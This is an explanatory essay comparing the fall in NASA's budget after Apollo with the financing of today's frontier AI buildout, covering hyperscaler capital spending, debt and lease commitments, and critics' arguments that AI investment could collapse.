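# Could frontier AI investment collapse the way post-Apollo space funding did?

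## What is being compared: a government programme and a private investment boom

Apollo was the United States programme that first landed people on the Moon, in July 1969. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), a civilian agency that Congress created in 1958, ran the programme. NASA's budget peaked in the mid-1960s, before the landing. Its purchasing power then fell by more than half within about a decade and has never returned to that peak.

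Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building and running them. The companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier labs. Above all, they need compute, the computing power used to train models and run them for users. It comes from specialised chips in very large data centres. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a typical 200-megawatt training campus costs about $8.2 billion, with two-thirds spent on computing equipment and one-third on the building and its power supply. Such a campus uses about as much electricity in a year as 170,000 American households.

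Apollo and the AI buildout both put a lot of money into specialised hardware quickly. Whether AI funding could collapse as NASA's did depends first on who pays, and Apollo's government funding has little in common with the private investment behind AI.

### NASA's one payer

Congress funds NASA one year at a time. Each February the White House sends Congress a request, and committees in the House and Senate write their own versions. Both chambers must then pass a bill, and the president must sign it, before the fiscal year starts on 1 October (1 July in Apollo's day). Otherwise, according to The Planetary Society, an American non-profit that campaigns for space exploration, NASA loses its authority to spend and cannot pay its contractors or staff. Most federal spending, including pensions, health insurance for the elderly and interest on the debt, does not face this risk because standing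 law authorises it. NASA competes for the remainder, which is less than 30 percent of federal spending, and defence takes about half of that.

NASA's budget can be measured by appropriations, the money Congress authorises the agency to commit, or by outlays, the money the agency pays out in a year. Appropriations peaked at $5.25 billion in fiscal 1965, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. Outlays peaked at $5.93 billion in 1966, according to yearly figures from OpenTheBooks, a group that tracks public spending. Contractors bill as they build, so NASA pays out one year's appropriation over several years.

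For Apollo, Congress appropriated tax money to NASA, which paid contractors such as Grumman, the builder of the lunar module, and they paid their suppliers. NASA still works this way. The Planetary Society reports that 73.5 percent of NASA's budget recently went to contracts with nearly 5,000 businesses, non-profits and universities. Nobody in the Apollo chain had lent money against future sales of Moon landings. But the lunar module had no other buyer, and when political support fell and Congress voted less money, spending shrank all along the chain.

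NASA's budget shrank in steps. Except after the 1986 Challenger disaster, Congress has never set it more than 11 percent below or 9 percent above the White House request. Its fall of more than half therefore took years of lower requests as well as cuts by Congress.

### AI's many payers

The money spent on building data centres is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly buildings, chips and power equipment. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that run cloud data centres at the largest scale. Money reaches those data centres by at least six routes.

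The oldest source of funding is profit. A shop pays Google for an advertisement, and Google's parent, Alphabet, pays its staff and other running costs. What remains is operating cash flow, and Alphabet spends part of it on chips for a data centre it owns. The cash left after capex is free cash flow. For years profit was nearly enough by itself. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the combined capex of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. The projection for 2026 is over $800 billion, which would exceed the five companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. The group would then have no free cash flow left, and the difference would have to come from savings or outsiders.

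Bonds are the simplest form of outside funding. A pension fund that buys a Meta bond lends to the whole company, so Meta owes the interest even if the data centre it builds with the money never earns anything. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has described a general shift in AI funding from cash flow to bonds and other debt.

Private loans often finance a single site, so the lender relies on that site's rent. Meta's Hyperion campus, a project of about 2 gigawatts and $30 billion, is the best-documented case. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the deal in the March 2026 draft of the same paper. Meta sold 80 percent of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then borrowed $27 billion to pay for construction. Meta is to pay rent on the finished campus from 2029, and that rent should repay the lenders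 by 2049.

Meta has agreed to five four-year leases on the campus but can leave at any renewal. If it does, the campus goes up for sale, and Meta must cover any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. Accounting rules let Meta keep both the future rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet for now, even though it will certainly have to pay one or the other. The arrangement carries an interest rate at least one percentage point higher than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds, which adds up to more than $5 billion over the life of the debt.

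Hyperion is an example of a compute commitment, a contract to buy or lease computing power for years ahead that the buyer often cannot cancel. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments among the hyperscalers, including $660 billion off their balance sheets. Much of the lending behind such deals comes from private credit funds, which pool investors' money and lend it without going through a bank or the public bond market. Morgan Stanley expected these funds to supply about $800 billion of the $2.9 trillion needed for hyperscalers' extra compute between 2025 and 2028. Debt of all kinds would cover about 40 percent of the $2.9 trillion, and equity, largely the hyperscalers' own, would cover the rest.

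Neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out, rely on debt even more heavily. CoreWeave buys chips from Nvidia with borrowed money, and its ability to repay lenders depends on rent from customers such as Microsoft or OpenAI. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, cites a *New York Times* report that CoreWeave signs data centre leases of 15 years or more but rents the capacity out for shorter terms. It could therefore still owe rent on a data centre after its customers' contracts end.

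Other investors buy ownership. In a venture round, a fund buys new shares in a company that is not yet on the stock market. If the company is a frontier lab, much of the money goes to a hyperscaler or neocloud as payment for compute, and that provider uses it to pay for its next data centre. The labs also rely on the hyperscalers' credit. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that, as of March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have raised infrastructure loans on this scale alone, so they were in effect relying on the hyperscalers' standing with lenders. Companies can also raise money from a wider set of buyers by selling shares to the public. Nscale, a neocloud building data centres for Anthropic and others, was planning a public share sale of up to $3 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to Parekh.

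Some of these investors are also suppliers. In circular financing, a company invests in or lends to customers who spend the money on its own products. For example, a chipmaker invests in a lab, the lab pays a cloud company, and the cloud company buys the chipmaker's chips. The chips are real, but the sale is weak evidence of what buyers outside the circle would pay.

The last of the six routes is customer spending. A subscriber pays a lab, the lab pays for compute, and the owner of the data centre pays its lenders. Customers are the only people on these routes who are not hoping to get their money back with a gain. Bondholders, private credit funds, venture investors and Alphabet's shareholders, who could have had larger dividends if the company built less, are all putting up money now and relying on what customers pay later for their return.

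Congress paid for Apollo to land people on the Moon and did not expect a financial return, so no shortfall in revenue could have bankrupted NASA. The AI companies have no such protection. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter put 2025 capital expenditure at the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion, with roughly double that forecast for 2026. They argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match.

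Government pays for little of the AI investment boom, though some American states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. It could pay for more through a backstop, a promise to cover losses or guarantee loans if private finance fails. Supporters of a backstop would probably use the mission framing that won support for Apollo, which justifies spending by a national goal, such as winning a race with a rival, rather than by commercial return.

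### The two sums in the same units

NASA spent $5.93 billion in fiscal 1966, or 4.4 percent of total federal outlays of about $134.5 billion. Those outlays equalled about 17 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced, so NASA's spending at its peak was about three-quarters of 1 percent of GDP. In 2024, 4.4 percent of the $6.8 trillion the federal government spent would have been about $300 billion, but NASA had about $25 billion.

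AI investment has no budget line, so hyperscaler capex is one of the main proxies for it. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that every source for AI spending has problems of attribution and scope, and three careful estimates differ widely.

| What is measured | Yearly sum | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| NASA outlays, fiscal 1966 | $5.9 billion | about 0.75% |
| Epoch AI: AI data centre investment in the US, first quarter of 2026 | about $250 billion at a yearly rate | about 0.8% |
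| Goldman Sachs: AI investment in the US, 2026 | $581 billion | 1.8% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh: US buildout, average for 2025 to 2032 | about $1.3 trillion | 3.63% |

The middle estimate, from Goldman Sachs (2026) in *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026*, starts with the $794 billion that analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend and adds spending by other AI-exposed companies, including private and foreign ones. Goldman Sachs then subtracted what the hyperscalers were already spending in 2022, reasoning that nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI, and assigned the remainder to the countries where the projects are located. The result is about $1 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States. Two cross-checks, one based on official investment and trade statistics, gave similar totals.

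Van Nieuwerburgh bases the estimate on sites in the American pipeline, at a cost of about $41 billion per gigawatt. Sites totalling 183 gigawatts would open by 2032, and another 118 gigawatts would open later. The first group would cost about $7.5 trillion, and spending by 2032 on the second group helps bring the total to $10.3 trillion.

The two figures differ partly because they cover different years. Goldman Sachs expects its measure to climb to 2.5 percent of GDP in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028, which closes about half the gap. Much of the rest comes from counting plans instead of budgets. The 3.6 percent figure is based on a list of future campuses, with no 2022 baseline subtracted, and it makes the large assumption that developers will finish them. Parekh reports that in October 2026 the investment firm Bernstein judged only about 35 percent of the planned American pipeline credible.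 The paper's estimate has also changed quickly, from $8.2 trillion and 2.8 percent of GDP in the March draft. The 1.8 percent is the better guide to what companies are spending now, and the 3.6 percent shows what they would spend if they built nearly everything they have announced.

Epoch AI, a research group, gets a lower number because it works from national statistics. It extends the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers, counts only the growth above that trend as AI, and estimates items such as networking equipment separately.

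On the narrowest count, AI investment is about as large a share of the economy as NASA was at its height. On Goldman's figure it is more than twice as large, and on Van Nieuwerburgh's nearly five times. The AI figures also leave out the labs' payrolls, while NASA's include its staff. The Planetary Society's *Artemis vs. Apollo* puts the cost of Apollo up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. On Goldman's figure, American AI investment reaches that total in six months.

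Apollo-era NASA spending and the AI investment boom are more alike in growth rate than in size. NASA's outlays grew by about 47 percent a year between 1962 and 1966. If the 2026 projection holds, the five hyperscalers' capex will have grown by about 42 percent a year since 2020.

### Collapse, correction and contraction

A contraction is any large fall in spending, whether or not spending recovers. A correction is a sharp fall in spending or share prices followed by recovery within a few years. A collapse is a fall of half or more in inflation-adjusted yearly spending, with no return to the old level within a decade, as happened to NASA's spending after Apollo.

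Starting from Goldman's $581 billion, a collapse would mean that American AI investment fell below about $290 billion in 2026 dollars and was still short of $581 billion in the second half of the 2030s. If it fell to $250 billion in 2028 and was back above $581 billion by 2031, that would be a correction, no matter how many companies failed. A recovery that took seven or eight years would fit neither word well. Even if AI investment halved, it would be about 0.9 percent of GDP, which is more than NASA's share in 1966.

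The measure of spending has to stay the same throughout. Switching from Goldman's figure one year to Epoch AI's the next would make spending appear to have more than halved even if it had not changed.

For the first year or two, a correction and a collapse look the same, with cancelled orders, falling share prices and lay-offs. The difference is whether the funders come back, which depends on why they were paying. Someone can therefore consistently think that a sharp correction in AI spending is likely and a collapse unlikely. Much of the disagreement about the Apollo comparison comes from people using one word for both.

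Some argue that AI investment could fall as NASA's funding did, because it too rests on a sense of urgency that may fade before the returns arrive. Others argue that AI is different because it has paying customers, whose money depends on neither a yearly vote nor a national goal. A third group compares AI instead with railways, telecoms networks and the past slumps in AI research known as AI winters, in which funding fell and later recovered.

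## How and why NASA's funding fell, 1965 to 1975

NASA's appropriations began to fall four years before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. They peaked in fiscal 1965, which ran from July 1964 to June 1965, then fell by $75 million the next year and by another $207 million the year after, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's history of the lunar missions. Outlays, which lag behind appropriations, began to fall a year after appropriations did.

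The appropriations in the table below come from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. Their 1998-dollar equivalents come from *Space Activities of the U.S. Government*, a table in the same volume. The outlays come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, and NASA's share of all federal outlays comes from *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2007, Historical Tables*.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation ($ million) | Appropriation in 1998 dollars ($ million) | Outlays ($ million) | Share of federal outlays |
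|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 5,100 | 23,159 | 4,171 | 3.5% |
| 1965 | 5,250 (peak) | 23,518 (peak) | 5,092 | 4.3% |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 22,800 | 5,933 (peak) | 4.4% (peak) |
| 1967 | 4,966 | 21,388 | 5,425 | 3.4% |
| 1968 | 4,587 | 19,154 | 4,722 | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 3,991 | 16,053 | 4,251 | 2.3% |
| 1970 | 3,746 | 14,431 | 3,752 | 1.9% |
| 1971 | 3,311 | 12,116 | 3,382 | 1.6% |
| 1972 | 3,307 | 11,510 | 3,423 | 1.5% |
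| 1973 | 3,406 | 11,315 | 3,312 | 1.3% |
| 1974 | 3,037 | 9,664 | 3,255 | 1.2% |
| 1975 | 3,229 | 9,582 | 3,269 | 1.0% |

In 1998 dollars, NASA's appropriation fell by 59 percent from 1965 to 1975. It dropped below half of its peak in fiscal 1972 and kept falling every year until 1977. The highest later appropriation in the series, which ends in 1998, was $16.5 billion in 1991, still 30 percent below the 1965 level.

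More than half of the ten-year fall in NASA's funding came before the first Moon landing in July 1969. Adjusted for inflation, the fiscal 1969 appropriation was already 32 percent below its peak. The White House had settled its fiscal 1970 request by the spring of 1969, and the fiscal 1970 budget left funding 39 percent below the peak.

Most of the fall came from budget cuts in the late 1960s, but the last part came from inflation. Congress gave NASA about $3.3 billion in 1971 and about $3.2 billion in 1975, while prices rose by 23 percent. Without the decade's 51 percent inflation, NASA would have lost 38 percent of its budget, a deep cut but less than the halving that defines a collapse.

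### Kennedy's race and Johnson's economies

In 1961 the Soviet Union led the United States in crewed spaceflight, and President John F. Kennedy's administration wanted a contest it could win. According to *Apollo, Artemis, and beyond* (Gangale, 2026), the administration reasoned that the United States could put people on the Moon first, and do so before the end of a second Kennedy term. The internal schedule set the first landing for mid-1967. NASA's appropriation rose from $964 million in fiscal 1961 to $5.1 billion in fiscal 1964.

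Kennedy's own involvement grew out of a budget dispute. On 22 March 1961, James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, asked Kennedy to restore money cut by the Bureau of the Budget, the White House office that reviewed every agency's request before it went to Congress. *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (Levine, 1982) traces the decision to go to the Moon back to that meeting. For several years afterwards, Webb could appeal the Bureau's decisions to the president and expect a hearing.

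Kennedy made no commitment to any program after the Moon landing. In December 1962 he postponed a flight test of a nuclear rocket that engineers wanted for a mission to Mars, saying the order was "first, our moon landing, and then consider Mars". A year later his successor, Lyndon Johnson, cancelled the test.

White House budget requests for NASA peaked before appropriations did, at $5.71 billion for fiscal 1964. Congress cut that request by 10.7 percent, and the White House asked for less in each of the next three years than it had for 1964. In January 1965 the Bureau of the Budget pressed NASA into dropping its requests for a very large liquid-hydrogen engine, a nuclear power system and a giant solid-fuel motor. Levine calls this the first major cut by the Bureau and the president since early 1961.

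By then Johnson was also committed to the Great Society, a set of programmes in health, education and poverty relief, and to the war in Vietnam. Most of the important Great Society laws had passed by 1965, and the war was taking a growing share of the budget. Budget examiners began to ask NASA for things they had not needed a few years before, such as alternatives to its existing programmes and estimates of what space exploration was worth. Webb could no longer get cuts reversed. According to Levine, Johnson told Webb in 1966, "I have got problems and you fellows are not cooperating with me."

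The decisive year was 1967. In January a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts. Members of Congress were angry about the fire and almost as angry about how NASA had chosen the spacecraft's contractor. NASA also refused to publish an internal report criticizing that contractor. Levine judges that the agency needed about eighteen months to regain the lost support.

During those months Congress cut NASA's request for fiscal 1968 by more than $500 million, or 10 percent, and Johnson did not resist. The government had expected a deficit of $8.1 billion that year, but by August 1967 the president feared one of up to $29 billion. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts that Johnson gave that warning while signing NASA's authorisation bill, and spoke of having "to distinguish between the necessary and the desirable".

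Apollo itself lost only 2 percent of its request that year, and the cuts fell on what was meant to come after it. Congress cut Apollo Applications, a plan to reuse Apollo hardware in Earth orbit, by 31 percent and space science by 22 percent. It eliminated Voyager, an uncrewed mission to Mars (the later probes of that name are unrelated), along with all advanced mission studies. The next year was similar. According to *Moonport*, NASA's history of its launch site, Apollo got all but $14 million of the $2.04 billion that Johnson requested for fiscal 1969. Apollo Applications, which was becoming the Skylab space station, got $150 million of the $440 million requested.

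NASA's total funding shrank while the Moon landing stayed on track, and each year's cuts removed some of the work that might have kept spending up after 1969.

Ending production of the Saturn V, the rocket that launched the Moon missions, had the most far-reaching effects. NASA had ordered 15. Gangale writes that the Congress of 1967 and 1968, which was paying for an expensive war, was unwilling to authorise another batch. NASA had no approved mission that needed a sixteenth rocket, so production stopped at the fifteenth. Other projects ended with it, including NERVA, a nuclear engine that was meant to power an upper stage for the Saturn V and now had no vehicle to fly on.

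According to Levine, the Bureau then had only three or four examiners for NASA's whole submission, against several dozen NASA budget officers, so it concentrated on a few large programmes that looked weak. After 1967 the examiners could count on the White House not to intervene. Once the Bureau saw that Congress had cut NERVA in 1967, it trimmed the programme every year. It cut the fiscal 1972 request from about $32 million to $9.9 million, and NASA ended the programme in January 1972.

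### Nixon and the plan for Mars

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 and soon cut NASA's budget for the coming year out of concern about inflation. Meanwhile, the Space Task Group, a panel led by Vice President Spiro Agnew, worked out what NASA should do after Apollo. Its members included Thomas Paine, Webb's successor at NASA.

The panel reported in September 1969, two months after the Moon landing, and offered three programmes. The most ambitious called for a station in lunar orbit by 1978, a lunar base and a 50-person station in Earth orbit in 1980, and a first crewed flight to Mars in 1983. By 1976 it would have cost $8 billion a year. The cheapest delayed the base and the Earth station by three years and left the date for Mars open. It would have cost slightly more than $4 billion a year through the 1970s.

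Nixon did not request funding for any of them. The White House requested $3.33 billion for fiscal 1971, well short of what even the cheapest programme required, and Congress cut another 2 percent. NASA did not receive $4 billion in any year until 1978, by which time a dollar bought much less.

Apollo's budget was no longer protected from cuts. Just before the first landing, NASA planned nine more flights by June 1971, one every 11 weeks. Scientists objected to the pace because they wanted time to study the samples. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, warned Congress that repeat visits without clear objectives would damage support for the space programme. NASA spread the flights out, partly to keep a steady workload at the launch site. Then Apollo's budget for fiscal 1971 fell to nearly half the previous year's. Much of the drop was planned, because the hardware was already built, but the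 rest forced NASA to cancel missions.

Because of the shortfall, NASA had cancelled Apollo 20 by March 1970 and delayed Apollo 18 and 19 to 1974. It cancelled those two as well in September 1970, after a further $50 million cut. Levine attributes the loss of the last two flights to the Bureau, not Congress, though the Bureau may have acted to prevent deeper cuts by members of Congress who were looking for savings. Gangale adds that NASA gave up two Moon missions to free money for a start on the space shuttle, a reusable vehicle for carrying people and cargo into Earth orbit, in which it was by then putting its hopes. The last Apollo Moon mission, Apollo 17, flew in December 1972.

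Nixon approved the shuttle in 1972. It was the only Space Task Group proposal to survive. Gawdiak and Fedor (1994) note in *NASA Historical Data Book, Volume IV* that it was cheaper and smaller than NASA had wanted. The shuttle gave the agency work for decades but did not restore its budget, and NASA's real appropriation kept falling for five years after the approval.

### The jobs

Space employment fell faster than NASA's spending. According to *American Space Programme Diminishes*, a 1968 NZPA-Reuter report, about 420,000 people worked on space projects at companies, universities and government centres in 1966. By April 1968 the number was below 300,000 and falling by 4,000 a month, and NASA officials expected it to reach 270,000 by July. NASA's outlays fell by about 20 percent between fiscal 1966 and 1968, while jobs fell by at least 29 percent.

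Rocket builders cut jobs first because their development work was nearly complete. The Michoud plant in New Orleans, which assembled the first stages of Saturn rockets, went from 13,000 workers in 1966 to 7,000. The engine maker Rocketdyne shrank from 20,000 workers to 11,500 in four years and closed its factory in the small town of Neosho, Missouri, which lost $10 million a year in wages. One report forecast that NASA might have five or six Saturn V rockets left over after the first Moon landing.

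On 9 November 1967, the day the Saturn V first flew, NASA headquarters confirmed that the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, where Wernher von Braun's team had developed the rocket, would have to cut 700 posts. *Power to Explore*, the centre's official history, records that a union won an injunction and a settlement reduced the compulsory dismissals to 57. By May 1968, 787 people had still left, many by retirement or transfer. Of the 145 scientists and engineers who left, 113 were under 40. Marshall was allowed to replace only one departure in fourteen, and recruiting from universities became harder because new staff would be the first to go in another round of cuts. The cuts therefore removed many of the people Marshall would have needed to rebuild.

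Employment at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida fell from a peak of 26,000 in 1968 to 16,235 by mid-1970, according to *Moonport*. Space work had provided more than 40 percent of the jobs in the surrounding county, and newspapers reported empty houses and long queues at the employment office. Yet the county's unemployment rate never went above 6.5 percent. Contractors moved many of their people to jobs elsewhere, and retirees bought the houses.

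Growth in the aircraft business also offset some of the decline in space work for a time. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures*, sales of space vehicles peaked at $5.97 billion in 1966 and fell 28 percent by 1969. But aircraft sales rose by almost half between 1966 and 1968, and total aerospace employment grew from 1.30 million to 1.42 million, so engineers who lost jobs on Saturn in those two years had a growing industry to move to. In 1969 aircraft sales fell too, and the industry as a whole began to lay people off. NASA's own staff shrank more slowly than its contractors' but for longer. Gawdiak and Fedor put NASA's loss between 1969 and 1978 at almost 10,000 people, about a third of its staff.

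### What the public thought

Apollo was less popular before the landing than many people remember. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) collected surveys from the whole period. Throughout the 1960s, between 45 and 60 percent of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. Only one poll, taken in July 1969, the month of the landing, found a majority (53 percent) who thought Apollo was worth its cost.

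Most people also did not care much about the race. The New Atlantis, an American journal of science and politics, reported that in 1964 only 26 percent wanted the country to "go all out" to beat the Russians to the Moon. In a 1965 poll that let people choose three priorities for the government, 4 percent chose reaching the Moon first. In April 1970, nine months after the landing, 39 percent told the pollster Harris that the landing had been worth $4 billion a year for nine years, and 56 percent said it had not.

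These answers depend heavily on the wording. Most of the questions mentioned the cost, and in one 1961 poll the programme was about twice as popular when the question left the cost out. Some surveys also found support, such as one in October 1965 in which more than half of respondents favoured government spending on a Moon landing. Launius notes that most people did not want the space budget cut. In the summer of 1965, a third favoured a cut and 16 percent an increase. Americans probably liked the space programme, but did not want to pay much for it and ranked it below most other things the government did.

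Public opinion hardened against the spending for a while. In 1973, when the budget had already halved in real terms, 59 percent of Americans still said the country was spending too much on space. By the early 1980s the figure was about 40 percent, possibly because people had noticed the cuts. The television station KEYT reports that in 1979, 41 percent thought the Moon landing's costs were justified, and around its fiftieth anniversary, 64 percent did.

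### Weighing the explanations

NASA's funding began to fall in 1965, when no American had yet left Earth orbit, so Apollo's success cannot explain the fall. NASA's historians often say that Apollo was a victim of its own success, which is plausible as an account of the public mood. Gawdiak and Fedor write that overtaking the Soviet programme dulled the public's appetite for new feats, and *Moonport* reports the same sense of anticlimax by the second landing.

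Some of the fall in NASA's funding was the ordinary end of a construction project. Apollo's largest costs came early, when contractors were designing the rocket and spacecraft and NASA was building its test stands and launch pads. Crewed spaceflight took 71 percent of NASA's outlays in 1966, and Levine attributes the downturn in the agency's research spending after that year mainly to the decline in this programme. Levine adds that finishing the facilities and standardising launch vehicles would have reduced total spending even if no other programme had competed for the money. The end of construction does not explain why so little new spending replaced what Apollo had used.

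*Moonport* names the easing of relations with the Soviet Union as probably the biggest reason for Apollo's decline, but that easing, like the Moon landing, came too late to start the fall in NASA's funding. The United States had won the space race by 1969, after trailing in 1961, and the two countries agreed on a joint flight before the last Apollo mission flew. However, the Soviet Union approved its own crewed lunar programme only in 1964 and was still pursuing it while Johnson and Congress were cutting NASA's budget. The polls also make it hard to believe that the public was following the race and then stopped.

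The rivalry with the Soviet Union mattered more to the people who set the budget. Launius argues that the political crisis behind the Moon decision passed quickly, and that the politicians who had made the decision soon had to reconsider it. On that view, fear of the Soviet Union was strong enough to start Apollo and, with so much already spent, to finish it, but too weak to win funding for anything new. The end of the race is therefore a good explanation for the fall in funding from 1969 to 1972, when Nixon could reject the Space Task Group's proposals without political damage.

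Vietnam and the Great Society are the usual explanation for the earlier years of the decline. The timing fits well, but the amounts fit less well. Defence outlays rose by $23.7 billion between fiscal 1966 and 1968, according to U.S. Government Printing Office figures, while NASA's fell by $1.2 billion, about a twentieth of that increase. Defence outlays then fell from $80.8 billion in 1969 to $75.0 billion in 1973, but NASA's budget did not recover.

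Levine also doubts that social spending explains the cuts. Johnson and Nixon did mean to protect their social programmes by cutting space, but Levine finds little evidence that Congress or the Bureau planned to move research money from space to those programmes. If social spending had caused the cuts, NASA's budget should have grown again once domestic spending slowed, and it did not. The war and the deficit seem to have determined when the cuts came. They forced Johnson to look for savings in 1966 and 1967, and NASA was one of the few large items that a president could cut without breaking a law or a promise to voters.

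Weak public support helps explain why NASA was so easy to cut, but not when the cuts came, because the programme was about as unpopular while its budget was growing as while it was shrinking. Kennedy and Johnson had built it up without majority support, and when Johnson stopped defending it, no large group of voters did so in his place.

Levine puts much of the blame on NASA itself, above all for failing to produce a long-range plan for after the landing. When Johnson asked in January 1964 what should follow Apollo, NASA sent back a report that listed possibilities without choosing among them. Webb was reluctant to commit the agency to anything specific, and NASA's case for spaceflight shifted between prestige, the space race and long-term benefits to everyone.

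Webb answered this criticism in a foreword to Levine's own book. He wrote that NASA's supporters had repeatedly warned that any sign of a large, costly programme after Apollo would lose the margin of support needed to finish Apollo. *Power to Explore* also calls the critics unduly harsh, since NASA began considering alternatives before the first Apollo flight and nobody foresaw how steep the decline would be.

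The events of 1969 are a partial test of this dispute. NASA had a dated, costed plan that year under the vice president's name, and the White House still declined to fund it. The plan came after Saturn V production had ended, and an earlier one might have done better. But the lack of a plan seems less important than NASA's failure to attract new clients with an interest in the space programme, which was Levine's other point. Von Braun's Marshall centre was, in the words of its history, "a tremendous solution looking for a problem". Even where space technology had a practical use, someone else was often responsible for that work. Surveying minerals from orbit, for example, was legally the Geological Survey's job, so NASA had to persuade that agency to want the service.

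The Defense Department faced the same Congress, war and inflation as NASA, but its space budget fell much less. Between 1965 and 1975 it fell by 20 percent in 1998 dollars, while NASA's budget fell by 59 percent. By 1982 the military space budget was the larger of the two. The armed forces had a continuing use for satellites, so they did not need a new reason to fund them when the space race ended. Within NASA, too, work for outside users held up best. During the 1970s the agency launched more and more satellites for other government departments, private companies and foreign governments.

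So the explanations apply to different years. The completion of Apollo's heaviest work and Johnson's need for savings started the fall. The defeat of the rival, the lack of public pressure and the lack of other customers stopped anyone from reversing it, and inflation deepened it after 1971. Six conditions made that possible:

1. One payer supplied nearly all the money and set the amount afresh each year, in dollars that inflation was eroding.
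2. The programme had a finish line, and its most expensive work came several years before it.
3. The case for spending rested on a contest with a rival, and the rival fell behind.
4. The payer had other fast-growing commitments and needed savings at the moment when the programme's costs were already starting to come down.
5. Most of the public did not think the programme worth its cost, so politicians could cut it safely.
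6. The hardware had few uses beyond its original purpose, and nobody else wanted to pay for more of it.

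## The case that AI investment could fall as NASA's did

Hardly anyone argues that AI investment will follow Apollo's path, and nobody appears to have worked the argument out in full. The closest attempt is *Will The Money People Pull The Plug On The A.I. “Space Race”?* (2025), a short post on a software blog. Its writer grew up hearing that cities on the Moon were only years away, until the people with the money looked at the balance sheet and lost interest. In the post's comparison, today's most expensive models are the Moon landings and the Moon city is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The post predicts that investors will stop paying when AGI keeps failing to arrive.

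That account of NASA's cuts is imprecise. They began well before the first Moon landing and were made to save money, not because of a judgment about Moon cities.

Two of the most persistent critics of AI spending use other comparisons. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter on the technology industry's finances, compares it with subprime mortgages. Gary Marcus, professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, has compared it with airlines, the Vietnam War and WeWork, an office-rental company whose value collapsed before it could sell shares to the public. Both supply evidence for an Apollo-style fall, but the link to NASA's history is an inference that neither has made or endorsed.

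### A few payers who depend on each other

NASA depended on one payer, and Zitron argues in *Concentration Risk* (September 2026) that AI investment is similarly exposed, because most of its many payers form a single chain and a break anywhere would stop the money. By his account, the chain starts with software start-ups such as Harvey, which build their products on the labs' models, charge customers less than the models cost to run, and cover the gap with venture capital. Harvey raised more than $800 million in 2025 and ended the year with annualized revenue of about $190 million.

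The start-ups pay OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ramp, a financial technology company, 1 percent of business customers supply 80 percent of the two labs' business revenue, and those customers are disproportionately technology and AI companies. The labs provide more than 70 percent of the AI revenue of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and several smaller cloud providers. Those companies buy chips from Nvidia, which got 44 percent of its revenue in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year from three customers. So a few hundred companies supply most of the two labs' business revenue, and the labs' spending justifies about five cloud companies' purchases from Nvidia.

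The evidence is weakest at the start of the chain. Ramp's figures leave out very large customers such as Microsoft and the major banks. Zitron also cites Cursor, a coding tool on course to pay OpenAI more than $1 billion in 2026, as a sign of how much the labs rely on such customers. But OpenAI had just announced it was cutting Cursor off, which it probably would not have done if it were desperate for that revenue.

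Zitron's main claim is that the labs cannot pay what they have promised. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had committed about $1.3 trillion to compute. Zitron compares these commitments to mid-2000s mortgages that began with two or three years of low "teaser" payments, because the labs pay little when they sign and owe the full amount once the data centres open. At least $200 billion falls due in 2027. OpenAI spent $34 billion on operations in 2025 and took in $13 billion. Zitron calculates that to meet their obligations, the two labs would have to grow about tenfold in three years and then become profitable.

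In *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (1 December 2026), Zitron reports that the total has risen to $4.6 trillion across nine companies. That sum overstates the potential losses because it counts linked commitments separately. If Microsoft leases a data centre and OpenAI has promised to pay Microsoft for using it, both commitments can count towards the total.

The same article reports that Anthropic had $895 billion of commitments, of which it could not cancel $435 billion. Anthropic could therefore cancel about half of its promised spending, much as Congress could cut NASA's budget each year. The other half is harder to cut than NASA's budget was, because a lab with a binding contract must pay, renegotiate or default. Binding contracts would probably delay a fall in AI spending and then make it more abrupt.

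### A distant goal and thin returns

Those who think AI resembles Apollo argue that its investors, like Congress in the 1960s, are paying for the goal of AGI rather than for returns on today's products. *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, describes a small group of hyperscalers as the main source of American growth and their spending as a bet on AGI. In *The Second Worst $100B Investment in The History of AI?*, Marcus doubts that $100 billion will buy AGI and that customers would pay whatever price was asked for it.

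AI's backers may have more reason to lose patience than Apollo's did. Jon Bateman, interviewing Zitron on the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace podcast *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (2025), conceded that scientists already knew a Moon landing was possible when Kennedy committed to one. Nobody has shown that AGI is possible on any timetable.

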